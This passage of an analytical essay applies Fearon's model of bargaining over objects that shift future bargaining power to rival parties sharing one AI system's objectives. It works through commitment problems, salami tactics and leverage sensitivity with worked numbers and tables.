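# Bargaining over a shared AI when each share changes future bargaining power

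## Sharing one AI and the problem of keeping the bargain

When several states, companies or groups control one powerful AI, they have to agree on whose aims it serves and to what extent. Since the 1990s, political scientists have studied the closely related problem of how rivals divide territory or income when no court can enforce the division and either side can fight instead. Their models explain why rivals sometimes fight over something they could have split, leaving both worse off. The models concern states, territory and arms, so every AI example below extends them beyond their original subject.

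Suppose two rival states each have half of what they need to build an advanced AI. Party 1 has the chips, while Party 2 has the electricity and most of the engineers. They build one system, in a data centre that both staff, to plan research, allocate computing time and advise on industrial policy. Before they switch it on, they must agree on what goals it will pursue where their interests conflict.

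One way to settle this is to give each party a share of the AI's objectives. Let x be the weight, between 0 and 1, on party 1's gains, so that party 2's gains have weight 1 − x. At x = 0.5, the AI counts a gain to either party equally. At x = 0.7, it counts a gain to party 1 a little more than twice as much as the same gain to party 2. A share could also mean a fraction of the computing time, or of the days on which a party gives the instructions. In the bargaining models, x is simply the fraction of the total benefit that party 1 receives. This fraction can differ from the weight, since a system that maximises a weighted sum may give nearly everything to the party with the heavier weight, but the simpler definition is enough to show how the bargaining works.

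If the talks fail, party 1 can pull out its chips and party 2 can cut the power. Either can try to seize the building, sabotage the system, or copy the model and finish it alone. All of these count as breakdown, and all waste something. A party's leverage is what it could secure for itself in a breakdown.

Even after signing an agreement, the parties can reopen the division whenever developers retrain or replace the AI system, because each new version needs objectives. A party that has gained leverage since the last round has a reason to ask for more, and if the parties are rival states, no court above them can hold that party to the old terms.

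The case is invented. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported this from the White House's account in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported it from the Chinese side. After the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). None of the reported terms puts an AI system under joint control, though there are proposals for a joint laboratory.

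### The shares that both parties prefer to breakdown

Suppose that, in a single round of bargaining, party 1 would prevail in a breakdown with probability 0.6, that whoever prevails gets the whole AI, and that breakdown destroys 20% of its value. Party 1 then expects 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 from breakdown, and party 2 expects 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. These add up to 0.80, and the other 0.20 is lost. Party 1 prefers any share above 0.48 to breakdown. Party 2 needs more than 0.32, so it prefers any deal that leaves party 1 with less than 0.68. Both parties therefore prefer a deal to breakdown if party 1's share is between 0.48 and 0.68, which is the bargaining range.

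In general, if party 1 prevails with probability p and breakdown destroys a fraction d, the range of shares both parties would accept runs from (1 − d)p to (1 − d)p + d. Its width is always d. With d = 0.2, raising p from 0.6 to 0.8 moves the range from 0.48–0.68 to 0.64–0.84. If breakdown destroys only 5%, the range at the original odds shrinks to 0.57–0.62. Which share the parties pick from the range depends on how they bargain. A party that can make one final offer will leave the other barely better off than under breakdown, so with p = 0.6 and d = 0.2, party 1 would ask for very nearly 0.68.

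James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) illustrates the general argument with two people dividing $100. They can fight at a cost of $20 each, with an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so both prefer any split that gives each of them at least $31 to fighting. Fearon treats the losses from fighting as fixed amounts, c₁ and c₂, so the range of splits that both sides prefer runs from p − c₁ to p + c₂. Robert Powell's *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* instead has fighting destroy a fraction of the future benefits, as with the 20% above.

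Fearon needed three assumptions. The first is that there is some true probability that party 1 would prevail, even if the parties' estimates of it differ. The second is that neither party likes gambling for its own sake, so each finds getting half for certain at least as good as an even chance of all or nothing. If they dislike risk, the range is wider, and it exists even when fighting costs nothing. The third is that the parties can divide what is at stake finely enough for a split to fall inside the range.

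Rivals can usually compromise even in disputes that seem to allow only two outcomes, which make that last assumption look weak. They can pay each other, link one issue to another, take turns or draw lots. One of Fearon's examples of such a dispute is the quarrel over which prince would take the Spanish throne, which set off the Franco-Prussian war. He also mentions Mafia bosses who avoided costly wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts. He concluded that when a dispute is indivisible in practice, the cause is usually something other than the issue itself, often domestic politics. Two parties sharing an AI could also, in principle, take turns holding the master key, even if only one can hold it at any moment.

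### Why the parties may still fail to agree

Wars happen even though there is always a deal that both sides prefer. Each side may expect to gain from fighting, but that doesn't explain why they fight, because a settlement inside the range would gain both of them more. Fearon asked what stops rational leaders from finding or keeping such a settlement, and he gave two main answers.

One obstacle is private information. Suppose party 1 puts its own chances of winning at 0.6, while party 2, which knows something about its engineers that party 1 does not, puts its own at 0.7. If a breakdown in bargaining would destroy 20% of the value, party 1 holds out for 0.48 and party 2 for 0.56, which adds up to more than the whole. With a loss of that size, no split looks acceptable to both parties once their estimates sum to more than 1.25. They could try to resolve this by sharing what they know, but each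 has a reason to exaggerate its strength, because a party that looks strong gets a better deal. Each therefore discounts what the other says. A party with a real advantage may also lose it by explaining it.

Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain of winning, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a 50% chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. It could not use this knowledge in the talks, because the Russians would not have believed a claim without evidence, and revealing enough of the war plan to convince them might have ruined it. Two developers sharing an AI could get stuck in the same way if one had a strong unreleased model of its own.

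The other answer is a commitment problem. The parties agree about the odds and can both see the deal that would suit them. The deal fails because at least one of them would later want to break it and be able to, and cannot commit in advance to keeping it.

A first-strike advantage alone can leave no division that both parties would keep. Suppose party 1 would prevail with probability 0.75 if it moved first and 0.45 if party 2 did, and that breakdown reduces each party's payoff by 0.1. Party 1 will hold back only if its share is at least 0.65, and party 2 only if party 1's share is at most 0.55. No share satisfies both conditions, although both parties would prefer a peaceful split giving party 1 0.6 to a fight in which they moved at the same time. Fearon doubted that this problem had ever caused a war by itself. Even in July 1914, when European leaders held extreme views about the value of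 attacking first, he did not find them reasoning that one side would attack however the dispute was settled. He thought it more plausible that first-strike advantages narrow the range of divisions both sides would accept, which makes other bargaining problems harder to solve.

The models that follow all belong to this second line. They examine whether bargaining can fail even when both parties know the odds, the costs and each other's preferences. Powell gives two reasons for this approach. First, a quarter of civil wars last ten years or more and a tenth last more than twenty-five, and it is hard to believe that the two sides still have much to learn about each other by then. Second, in many of the models built on private information, a party that knew all the facts would always concede enough to avoid a fight, however much that was. This fits poorly with cases such as Britain's attitude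 to Germany after the occupation of Czechoslovakia, when Britain seems to have decided it would rather fight than go on conceding.

Powell calls the choice a research "bet", and no theorem backs it. He acknowledges that private information may well matter in the first breakdown, before each side has learned from long fighting what the other can do. This limitation matters for a shared AI because the first breakdown may be the only one.

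### A promise that party 1 cannot keep

To see a commitment problem at work over time, we need two ideas from game theory.

The discount factor, δ, measures how much a party values the next round relative to this one. At δ = 0 only this round counts, and at δ = 1 the next round counts just as much. At δ = 0.9, a benefit of 1 is worth 0.9 if it comes next round and 0.81 the round after. A benefit of 1 in every round forever, starting with this one, is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

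A subgame perfect equilibrium is a set of plans, one for each party, that cover every situation that could arise, including those that never do. In any of these situations, neither party could do better by changing its plan from there on while the other kept to its own. This rules out empty threats and empty promises. For example, a party may threaten to cut the power if the other asks for more, but if doing so would leave it worse off when the moment came, the threat cannot be part of such an equilibrium.

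Fearon used both ideas in a model of preventive war. In each round, party 1 demands a share, and party 2 either accepts or breaks off bargaining. If party 2 breaks off, whichever party prevails controls everything from then on. Party 1's chance of prevailing is p₁ in the first round, then rises to p₂ in the second and stays there. Both parties know this in advance.

Suppose δ is 0.9, party 1's chances rise from 0.6 to 0.8, and each party loses 1 if bargaining breaks down, which equals one full round of the AI's benefits. If they break off at once, party 1 expects 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 and party 2 expects 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3. A permanent share of 0.6 for party 1 would give them 6 and 4, so both would gladly agree to it if it could hold.

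The parties can't keep this bargain. From the second round on, party 2 would expect only 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1 from a breakdown. Party 1 can then demand a share of 0.9, leaving party 2 with 0.1 a round, which is also worth 1, so party 2 gains nothing by refusing. In the first round, party 2 values that future at 0.9. Party 1 can add at most all of the first round's benefits, worth 1. Party 2 would therefore get at most 1.9 by going along and 3 by breaking off now, so it breaks off. Each party ends up 1 worse off than under the deal they both wanted.

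In Fearon's general form, with c for party 2's cost, this happens whenever

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

With the numbers above, the left side is 0.12 and the right side is 0.01. If party 1's chances rose to no more than about 0.68, it could give up enough in the first round to make up for everything party 2 stood to lose later. Patience makes the problem worse. At δ = 0.5, the first round is worth half of the total, and the same rise from 0.6 to 0.8 causes no breakdown at any cost c, because party 1 can hand over enough at the start.

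As Fearon puts it, the declining side fights because of the peace it would have to accept later. Party 2 is the declining side here, and it neither fears party 1's motives nor expects an attack. Party 2 also has its own commitment problem. If it could commit to breaking off in the second round rather than accepting 0.1, its leverage would not fall and it would have no reason to act early.

### Leverage that shifts because of the deal

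In the preventive-war model, party 1 gets stronger for reasons unrelated to the bargain. Fearon's historical example is the growth of Russia's army before 1914, which alarmed German leaders regardless of any concessions in the Balkans. He thought this growth made them more willing to risk war but was not the war's only cause. For a shared AI, the outside cause might be a party's own chip industry or a third country's export controls.

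Fearon treated separately the case in which a concession itself changes bargaining power. Territory is often a source of military strength, so a state that gives up a strategic hill loses land and becomes easier to attack later. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns could have spared the islands but refused, largely because they feared Stalin would use them to press for more, and the Winter War followed. Fearon says only that Stalin's inability to commit to demanding no more may have contributed to the war, and he notes that private information also caused trouble in the talks.

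The parties can try to compensate whoever is losing bargaining power for outside reasons, and a larger concession now always helps. But when bargaining power depends on each party's share of the AI, the concession that would satisfy one party today also strengthens it in later negotiations.

A shared AI could easily be of this second kind. Suppose party 2 lets party 1's share rise from 0.5 to 0.6. The AI spends more of its effort on party 1's research, perhaps including research on chips and cyber defence, and party 1's engineers learn more about how the system works. If the project broke up a year later, party 1 would be better placed to seize the system or build its own. Party 2 would have given up a tenth of the benefits and some of its ability to protect the rest, and it has to consider whether party 1 will later demand more than 0.6. Fearon studied this question for territory in a 1996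 model, in which the division in one round sets each side's odds of winning a war in the next.

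## A model in which today's division sets tomorrow's leverage

*Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) models states bargaining over territory, but Fearon thought the same problem could arise between firms that divide a market under the threat of a price war, or between political parties choosing the electoral rules they will later compete under. He did not discuss shared AI, where a round of bargaining would run from one retraining of the system to the next.

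Fearon found that under three conditions the parties never break off, although party 1 may end up with everything. Party 2 keeps bargaining under these conditions even though each concession weakens it further. In the preventive-war game, by contrast, party 2 broke off at the start because it foresaw that it would be weaker later.

### The rules and the payoffs from breakdown

Party 1 starts with a share x₀. In each round it announces a new division, xₜ, and party 2 either accepts it or breaks off bargaining. If party 2 accepts, party 1 receives xₜ for that round, party 2 receives 1 − xₜ, and the game moves on to the next round. If party 2 breaks off, one party wins everything permanently. Party 1's chance of winning is p(xₜ₋₁), which depends on the share it held in the previous round.

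Fearon pictures the new demand as a land grab. If party 2 resists at once, it fights at the old odds, because party 1 has not had time to turn the new land into strength. If party 2 accepts, party 1 enters the next round stronger. Party 2 cannot refuse the demand and keep the old division. In the AI version, party 1 has already deployed a retrained system with new weights, and party 2 must accept it or break up the project.

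Whoever wins a breakdown receives 1 in every round from then on, which is worth 1/(1 − δ). With breakdown costs of c₁ and c₂, the parties expect the following from breaking off in round t:

Party 1: p(xₜ₋₁)/(1 − δ) − c₁

Party 2: (1 − p(xₜ₋₁))/(1 − δ) − c₂

Suppose δ is 0.9, the odds are even, and in a breakdown each party loses 0.5, or half of one round's total benefits. Each party then expects 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 = 4.5.

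Fearon mentions a version in which fighting only moves the division to p(xₜ₋₁) and bargaining continues from there, instead of the winner taking everything. He reports very similar results.

### The largest demand that party 2 will accept

When party 1 announces xₜ, party 2 compares breaking off now with accepting. If it accepts, it gets 1 − xₜ this round and then faces another demand. Party 1 will push that next demand as far as it can, which leaves party 2 with just what a breakdown would be worth to it by then. Party 1 reasons the same way about the present round, so it picks the demand that makes accepting and breaking off equally good for party 2:

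(1 − p(xₜ₋₁))/(1 − δ) − c₂ = (1 − xₜ) + δ[(1 − p(xₜ))/(1 − δ) − c₂]

The left side is party 2's payoff from breaking off now. The right side is its payoff from accepting xₜ and moving on to a round in which its odds depend on xₜ. This is Fearon's equation 2 with party 2's share in place of its utility from that share, u₂(1 − xₜ). Each demand becomes the starting point for the next, so the equation generates the whole series of demands.

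Suppose party 1's chance of winning equals its share, so p(x) = x, and the parties start from an equal division with the values above. Breaking off is then worth 4.5 to party 2. If party 1 demands 0.505, party 2 gets 0.495 now. Breaking off next round would be worth 0.495 × 10 − 0.5 = 4.45 to party 2, or 4.005 after discounting. The total is 4.5, the same as breaking off now, and party 2 accepts. If party 1 demanded 0.52, accepting would be worth only 0.48 + 0.9 × 4.3 = 4.35, and party 2 would break off.

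### Why the parties never fight

There is nearly always a demand that balances the equation. If party 1 asked for nothing, accepting would be worth 9.55 to party 2, more than the 4.5 it expects from breakdown. If party 1 asked for everything, accepting would be worth nothing. The value of accepting falls steadily as the demand rises, so if the leverage function has no jumps, exactly one demand makes that value equal 4.5. The exception is when party 2 is so weak that it would give up everything rather than fight, in which case party 1 demands everything. The balancing demand can also be lower than party 1's current share, so that party 1 makes the concession.

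The game has exactly one subgame perfect equilibrium (Fearon's Proposition 1). In every round, whatever has happened before, party 1 demands the share that balances the equation. Party 2 accepts that demand or any smaller one, and breaks off if party 1 asks for more. Party 1 never asks for more, so there is no breakdown, even though neither party can promise anything about later rounds.

The proof begins with party 2, which can always break off next round. Accepting is therefore worth at least the right side of the equation, so party 2 will accept any demand below the balancing one. Party 1 can then get the balancing share by agreement and has no reason to settle for less. Since party 2 can't expect more than its breakdown value next round, it refuses any demand above the balancing one.

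The proof then has to show that party 1 would rather make this demand than provoke a fight. In the example, fighting is worth 4.5 to party 1, while the demand brings it at least 0.505 + 0.9 × (5.05 − 0.5) = 4.6. In general, party 1 prefers the demand because a breakdown is wasteful. As Powell points out in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), party 2 does no better than it would by fighting, so everything the parties save by avoiding a breakdown goes to party 1.

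Setting a limit on party 1's share does not help party 2. Suppose party 2 vows to break off if party 1 ever takes more than half, and party 1 takes 0.501. Accepting is now worth 0.499 + 0.9 × 4.49 = 4.54 to party 2, and breaking off is still worth 4.5. Party 2 would do worse by carrying out the vow than by dropping it, and party 1 knows this.

The result needs three conditions. As in a single round of bargaining, the parties must be able to divide the object finely enough, which here may mean into very small pieces, and neither can have a taste for risk. The new condition is that the leverage function must be continuous, so that a small change in share never causes a sudden change in odds. If the object can't be divided finely enough or the odds jump, the right demand may not exist and the parties may fight. Fearon thought the condition on risk probably held in most applications but was less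 sure of the other two.

A related model gives some reason for caution about parties that dislike risk. *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments* (Schwarz and Sonin, 2004) studies a weaker country that pays tribute to a stronger one. A single large payment does not secure peace, because the stronger country can take it and then ask for more. A steady stream of payments can secure peace if neither side minds risk, even if each payment strengthens the recipient. But the paper also gives an example in which both sides dislike risk and no peaceful equilibrium exists, whereas Fearon's game stays peaceful with such parties. The difference seems to lie in how much the weaker side can lose. In Fearon's game, party 2 can lose no more than its share, and it loses the whole share at once if it loses a fight. In Schwarz and Sonin's example, the tribute can grow without limit, each increase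 hurts more than the one before, and a war at least stops the payments from rising further.

### Losing everything a slice at a time

With p(x) = x and no dislike of risk, the equation has a simple solution, where c is party 2's cost of breakdown:

xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + c(1 − δ)²

Party 1's share grows by the same amount in every round until party 2 has nothing. The table shows how long this takes from an equal start.

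| δ | c | Added to party 1's share each round | Rounds to go from 0.5 to 1 at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.02 | 25 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.00125 | 400 |

Party 1 should take the last of party 2's share faster than the formula implies. In the first case, once party 1 holds 0.95, party 2 expects 0.05 × 10 − 0.5 = 0 from a breakdown, which is no better than giving up its remaining share. Party 1 can then take the rest in a single demand, in round 91. In the other two cases, this happens in rounds 16 and 381.

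Real states do not always concede without fighting. Fearon lists small powers that fought although they were nearly certain to lose: Denmark against Prussia in 1863, Finland against the Soviet Union and Poland against Germany in 1939, and Chechnya against Russia in 1994. They may have fought for reasons that his game leaves out. They may have wanted a reputation for resisting or hoped that another great power would step in, and their leaders may have had different incentives from their citizens.

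Political scientists call this gradual advance salami tactics. The term goes back at least to the late 1940s, when the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi used it to describe how he had got rid of his rivals. Maass's *Salami Tactics* (2021) defines it as the repeated use of limited faits accomplis, each too small to provoke major retaliation. A fait accompli is a change one side makes without the other's consent, leaving the other to accept it or try to undo it. Maass cites Dan Altman's finding that since the First World War states have been about nine times more likely to gain territory by fait accompli than by coercive threats. This gives some support to Fearon's choice to have party 1 act first and party 2 respond.

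In Maass's model, the target is unsure whether more demands will follow, and the tactic works best when the aggressor can ease that fear. In Fearon's game, Party 2 knows from the first round that it will lose everything, but it still gives up each slice because resisting would never leave it better off.

### Why patience shrinks the slices and costly breakdown enlarges them

When party 2 gives up a slice instead of breaking off, it delays the loss c from breakdown by one round. That delay is worth c(1 − δ), which is 0.05 in the first case of the table. But party 2 then loses the slice s in every round from now on, a discounted total of s/(1 − δ), or ten times s. Party 1 can raise s until this loss equals the gain from delay, at s = c(1 − δ)².

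Patience therefore shrinks the slices in two ways. A party that cares more about later rounds loses more from a permanent concession, and it gains less by delaying a cost. Fearon checked that the result still holds if breakdown reduces party 2's payoff by c′ in every round forever, instead of imposing a cost in a single round. The slice is then c′(1 − δ), which shrinks towards zero as δ approaches 1.

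A higher cost of breakdown weakens party 2's threat to break off, so party 1 can ask for more at a time. Raising c from 0.5 to 2 makes each slice four times as large. Only party 2's cost appears in the formula because party 2 decides whether to break off. Fearon notes that this depends on party 1's right to make take-it-or-leave-it offers. Under this formula, a party to a shared AI that had no fallback would probably lose ground quickly. If pulling out would leave party 2 without any advanced AI for years, its c is high, and keeping a modest system in reserve would slow its losses.

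The discount factor also depends on how long a round lasts. Fearon's rounds have to be long enough for a state to turn new territory into military strength. Suppose developers retrain the shared AI once a year, δ is 0.9 and a breakdown would cost party 2 half a year's benefits. Party 1 then gains 0.005 a year. If they retrained every six months, δ would be about 0.95 per round, and the same cost would equal a full round's benefits, so c would be 1. Each slice would be about 0.0026, and party 1 would still gain roughly 0.005 a year. Renegotiating more often therefore makes each slice smaller but does little to slow party 2's overall loss.

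### Must one concession lead to war, or freeze the division?

Without solving the model, one can easily argue for opposite conclusions, and Fearon set out both. One is that a single concession must lead to war. *Bargaining and War*, a review of formal models by Baliga and Sjöström (2013), describes this worry. If the weaker country expects the stronger one to make further demands, it may as well refuse the first, and then the stronger one attacks.

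Powell calls this supposition "not completely correct". Party 2 can foresee the later demands and work out how much it will lose to them. When leverage changes gradually, a small enough demand keeps that loss no larger than what party 2 gains by avoiding a breakdown now. Expecting further demands therefore makes the first concession small but does not rule it out. Baliga and Sjöström reach the same conclusion using a simpler version of the game in which neither side minds risk.

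In this model, each party's fear of strengthening the other slows changes in the division but does not freeze it. Suppose the parties were dividing something with no effect on leverage, such as the income from a product the AI had already designed, so that party 1's odds stayed at 0.5. With δ = 0.9 and c = 0.5, party 1 would demand 0.55 in the first round, an increase of c(1 − δ), and would never get more. When p(x) = x, party 2 resists harder because its leverage is at stake, and party 1 gets only 0.505 in the first round. But party 1 reaches 0.55 after ten rounds, and its share keeps growing. In general, party 1 takes 1/(1 − δ) rounds to reach the share it would have got at once with fixed odds, so the delay grows as the parties become more patient.

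The division would stop shifting only if party 2 could credibly refuse to give up even the smallest slice. It can't, because it would lose more by fighting over each slice than by conceding it, even when it clearly foresees the next demand.

### A peaceful path can still be a bad one

Fearon calls the bargaining efficient because the parties never lose any value to a breakdown. Efficiency in this sense doesn't determine who gets the benefits. In the table's first case, the two parties' payoffs add up to 10, the full value available. Party 1 gets 5.5 and party 2 gets 4.5, and by round 91 party 2 has no share.

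Party 2 would also get 4.5 from a permanent share of 0.45, so it values gradually losing everything as much as keeping nearly half forever. This is because it discounts future benefits. At δ = 0.9, a benefit in round 91 counts for less than a ten-thousandth of the same benefit today, so the rounds in which party 2 has nothing barely affect its total.

For a shared AI, this should worry anyone who cares about the later rounds for their own sake. The leaders who accept the early slices may be out of office long before the last one, while the people they represent would live with an AI that gives their interests no weight and have no leverage left to change it. A party could end up in this position even if it checked every renegotiation and found each time that accepting was at least as good as breaking off.

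Even the claim of efficiency weakens if the parties dislike risk because, as Powell notes, any division that keeps changing is then inefficient, whether or not anyone fights. Such parties would prefer a steady share to a large one that dwindles, but they have no way to commit each other to a steady division.

### How much depends on who makes the offers

When p(x) = x, party 1 gains only because it makes the offers. The parties start with equal shares and equal odds, and neither is ever dissatisfied. With half the benefits, party 2 expects 4.5 from a breakdown and 5 from keeping its half forever. If party 2 made the offers, it would take slices from party 1 in the same way. Fearon notes that other bargaining rules could give quite different results. If both parties named their demands at the same time and fought whenever the demands were incompatible, almost any path could be an equilibrium,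 as long as it moved slowly enough. With other leverage functions, the odds themselves can push the division towards one party or back towards the middle.

He also conjectured that if both parties had to agree to any change, a division that left neither dissatisfied would last. For a shared AI, this would mean keeping the old weights in force until both parties approve new ones. The rule would help party 2 only if party 1 could not install a new version without party 2's approval. Otherwise, party 2 would again have to choose between the new version and a breakdown.

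*Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (Pei 2025) shows that past concessions need not lead to steady losses, even when they make later ones more likely. In Pei's game, both players decide at the same time whether to stay flexible or to give up a little of their payoff to commit to a demand of at least half. If only one commits, it gets what it demanded. If both stay flexible, they divide the benefits as they did last time, so a player that wins a large share also sets a useful precedent. If both commit to incompatible demands, they lose that round's benefits and continue bargaining. Pei proves that when the players are patient and committing reduces their payoff only slightly, there are equilibria in which both demand exactly half in almost every round. There are also equilibria in which they waste much more of the benefits, so the result shows only that an equal division can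 last. The players never risk elimination, and their shares do not affect anyone's odds in a fight.

A third party could also change the result. *First They Came for the Others* (Che, Huang and Lim, 2026) studies an aggressor facing two possible victims, who would rather fight together than surrender but would rather surrender than fight alone. If the second victim knows that it will be next, it joins the first in fighting. The aggressor can therefore take them one at a time only if the second victim thinks that the first attack may have nothing to do with it. Two weaker parties sharing an AI with a stronger one might likewise be able to refuse demands that either would accept alone, provided each could see that its own share was next.

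## Where repeated concessions end

Whoever makes the offers ends up with everything in the special case where each party's odds in a breakdown equal its share. More generally, Fearon found that the long-run outcome depends mainly on how much a small gain in share improves a party's odds. If the odds respond weakly, concessions lead from almost any starting point to the same lasting division. A party that starts well ahead ends up with everything or nearly everything if the odds respond strongly.

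His measure of this sensitivity is b, the slope of the leverage function near an equal division. The simplest version is a straight line on which equal shares give equal odds:

p(x) = ½(1 − b) + bx

The line stops at 0 and 1 because it represents a probability. If party 1's share rises from 0.5 to 0.6, its chance of prevailing rises from 0.5 to 0.55 when b = 0.5, to 0.6 when b = 1, and to 0.7 when b = 2. For a shared AI, b would measure how much a larger weight in the system's objectives improves a party's chances of seizing or replacing the system.

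Fearon calls the case where b is below 1 "defence dominance" and the case where it is above 1 "offence dominance". He took the terms from international relations, where scholars use them for technology and terrain that make land hard or easy to conquer. Where defence is easy, a state that has lost some land can still fight effectively. He complains that the literature has never settled what the terms mean, and that some writers also use them for the advantage of striking first. Here they refer only to the slope.

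### From one share to the next

Party 1 still makes the offers. Putting the straight line into the equation that sets its demands gives a simple rule:

xₜ = A + B·xₜ₋₁

A = [½(1 − b)(1 − δ) + c(1 − δ)²] / (1 − δ + δb)

B = b / (1 − δ + δb)

Here c is party 2's cost of breakdown. At b = 1 the rule reduces to the fixed slice of c(1 − δ)² per round. For any other b there is a resting point, a share that reproduces itself:

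x* = A / (1 − B) = ½ + c(1 − δ)/(1 − b)

Each round multiplies the distance between party 1's share and the resting point x* by B. The share approaches x* when b is below 1, because B is then below 1 too, and moves away from x* when b is above 1, because B is then also above 1.

At the resting point, party 2 is indifferent between breaking off and keeping its present share forever. This happens when party 1's share exceeds its odds by c(1 − δ), which is party 2's cost of breakdown spread evenly over all future rounds. With δ = 0.9 and c = 0.5, this gap is 0.05. Party 1 can ask for more while the gap is smaller than that, but if the gap is larger, party 1 has to give something back or party 2 will break off.

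### Low sensitivity: a lasting share of 0.6

With b = 0.5, A is about 0.055 and B about 0.909, so the gap to the resting point shrinks by an eleventh each round. The resting point is 0.6, where party 1's odds are 0.55. The table shows party 1's share from three starting points.

| Round | Start at 0.2 | Start at 0.5 | Start at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.236 | 0.509 | 0.873 |
| 2 | 0.269 | 0.517 | 0.848 |
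| 3 | 0.299 | 0.525 | 0.825 |
| 10 | 0.446 | 0.561 | 0.716 |
| 20 | 0.541 | 0.585 | 0.645 |
| 50 | 0.597 | 0.599 | 0.603 |

In the last column, party 1 makes all the offers and still lowers its own share every round. Party 2 starts with a tenth of the benefits, which is worth 1 if it keeps that share forever. But it has a 30% chance of prevailing in a breakdown, so a breakdown is worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.5 = 2.5 to it. Party 1 therefore has to offer party 2 a larger share to prevent one.

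With these numbers, repeated concessions lead to 0.6 from any starting division that gives both parties something. A party that starts with nothing stays with nothing, because Fearon assumes that it has no chance of prevailing. The straight line gives a party with almost nothing odds of about a quarter, so the odds drop sharply to zero when a party has nothing at all.

The right to make offers still matters, but much less than it did when b was 1. Party 1 ends with a share of 0.6 when it makes the offers, and would end with 0.4 if party 2 made them and faced the same cost of breakdown. The advantage grows with the cost of breakdown, and the resting point rises to 0.7 at c = 1.

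### High sensitivity: the leader takes nearly everything

With b = 2, A is about −0.024 and B about 1.053, which puts the resting point at 0.45. If Party 1's share starts at exactly 0.45, it stays there. If it starts above or below, its distance from 0.45 grows by about 5.3% each round.

| Round | Start at 0.40 | Start at 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.397 | 0.503 |
| 2 | 0.395 | 0.505 |
| 3 | 0.392 | 0.508 |
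| 10 | 0.366 | 0.534 |
| 20 | 0.311 | 0.589 |
| 27 | 0.250 | 0.650 |
| 28 | 0.055 | 0.660 |
| 29 | 0.050 | 0.671 |
| 34 | 0.050 | 0.934 |
| 35 | 0.050 | 1 |

Both paths end abruptly because the odds reach their limits well before the shares do. From the equal start, party 1 holds a share of 0.72 after 33 rounds and would win with probability 0.94 if bargaining broke down. Fighting is then worth less than 0.07 to party 2. Party 1 takes most of the remaining share in round 34 and the rest in round 35.

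Party 1 starts with a share of 0.40, which shrinks even though party 1 makes every offer. Once the share falls to about 0.25, party 1 has practically no chance of winning, and party 2 leaves it only 0.05 per round, or 0.5 in total. That total exactly equals party 2's cost of breakdown, so party 2 would gain nothing by forcing a breakdown to take it. Fearon connects this remainder to a 1958 study of surrender by Paul Kecskemeti, who observed that the losing side in a war often keeps some bargaining power after its forces are gone. The winner would still have to use resources to enforce its will on every small matter.

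So the right to make offers saves party 1 from complete elimination, but not from near-elimination. It also gives party 1 the advantage from an equal start, and party 2 would need to begin with more than 0.55 to come out ahead.

### Diminishing and increasing returns

Where the concessions end depends on how party 2's fallback changes as it gives ground. At an equal division, keeping half forever is worth 5 to party 2 and breaking off is worth 4.5. Party 1 can exploit the difference of 0.5. If party 1's share rises to 0.6, keeping the rest forever is worth 4 to party 2.

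With b = 0.5, party 2 has a 45% chance of prevailing, and breaking off is also worth 4. Party 2 would lose nothing by fighting, so party 1 can take no more. With b = 2, party 2's chance has fallen to 30% and breaking off is worth only 2.5. The difference has grown from 0.5 to 1.5, so party 1 can demand more than before.

When sensitivity is low, a larger share therefore brings diminishing returns in leverage. A party that gives up benefits keeps most of its ability to fight, and becomes more willing to fight because it has less to protect. When sensitivity is high, returns increase, at least until the odds approach their limits. Each concession then reduces a party's strength by more than it reduces its benefits, which makes the next concession harder to refuse.

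Party 2 resists more at first when a small concession would do more damage to its leverage. From an equal start, party 1's first slice is 0.009 when b = 0.5, 0.005 when b = 1 and 0.003 when b = 2. But party 2 still gives way each time, and with b = 2 the slices grow. By round 24 party 1 has more than it would have had with b = 1, and it finishes in round 35 instead of round 91. Because the division moves least at first in the most dangerous case, someone who watched only the first few retrainings of a shared AI could easily think that case was the safest.

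Party 2 can lose everything even when b is just below 1. With δ = 0.9 and c = 0.5, the resting point reaches 1 when b reaches 0.9. For any b from 0.9 to about 1.11, party 1 takes everything from any starting point, only because it makes the offers. This middle band narrows as the loss from breakdown shrinks or the parties become more patient.

Fearon also got very similar results on a computer after replacing the straight line with the smooth curve p(x) = xᵃ/(xᵃ + (1 − x)ᵃ), whose slope at an equal division is a. On this curve, a party that holds a tenth of the benefits prevails a quarter of the time when a = 0.5 and about once in eighty attempts when a = 2.

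Jack Hirshleifer had found something similar in models where parties divide their resources between production and arms. In those models, only one party survives if a small edge in arms decides the contest. Fearon points out that the reasoning is different. When a small edge is decisive in Hirshleifer's models, both sides want to spend everything on arms, which leaves nothing to share. In Fearon's game, nobody chooses how much to arm, and the weaker side is eliminated through a series of agreements.

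Fearon made the broad prediction that small states should disappear into larger ones when military technology favours attack, and that secessionists should have better prospects when it favours defence. He thought this fitted some historians' accounts of how Europe came to have fewer and larger states. He admits that this support is loose, since the game has only two states and real ones can form coalitions.

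### When a party is dissatisfied

So far party 1 has made every offer. To find out what survives under other rules, Fearon needed a way to describe a party's position without reference to who proposes what. A party is dissatisfied at a division if it would rather break down now, with the odds which that division gives it, than live with the division forever. For parties that do not mind risk:

Party 1 is dissatisfied at x if p(x) > x + c₁(1 − δ)

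Party 2 is dissatisfied at x if p(x) < x − c₂(1 − δ)

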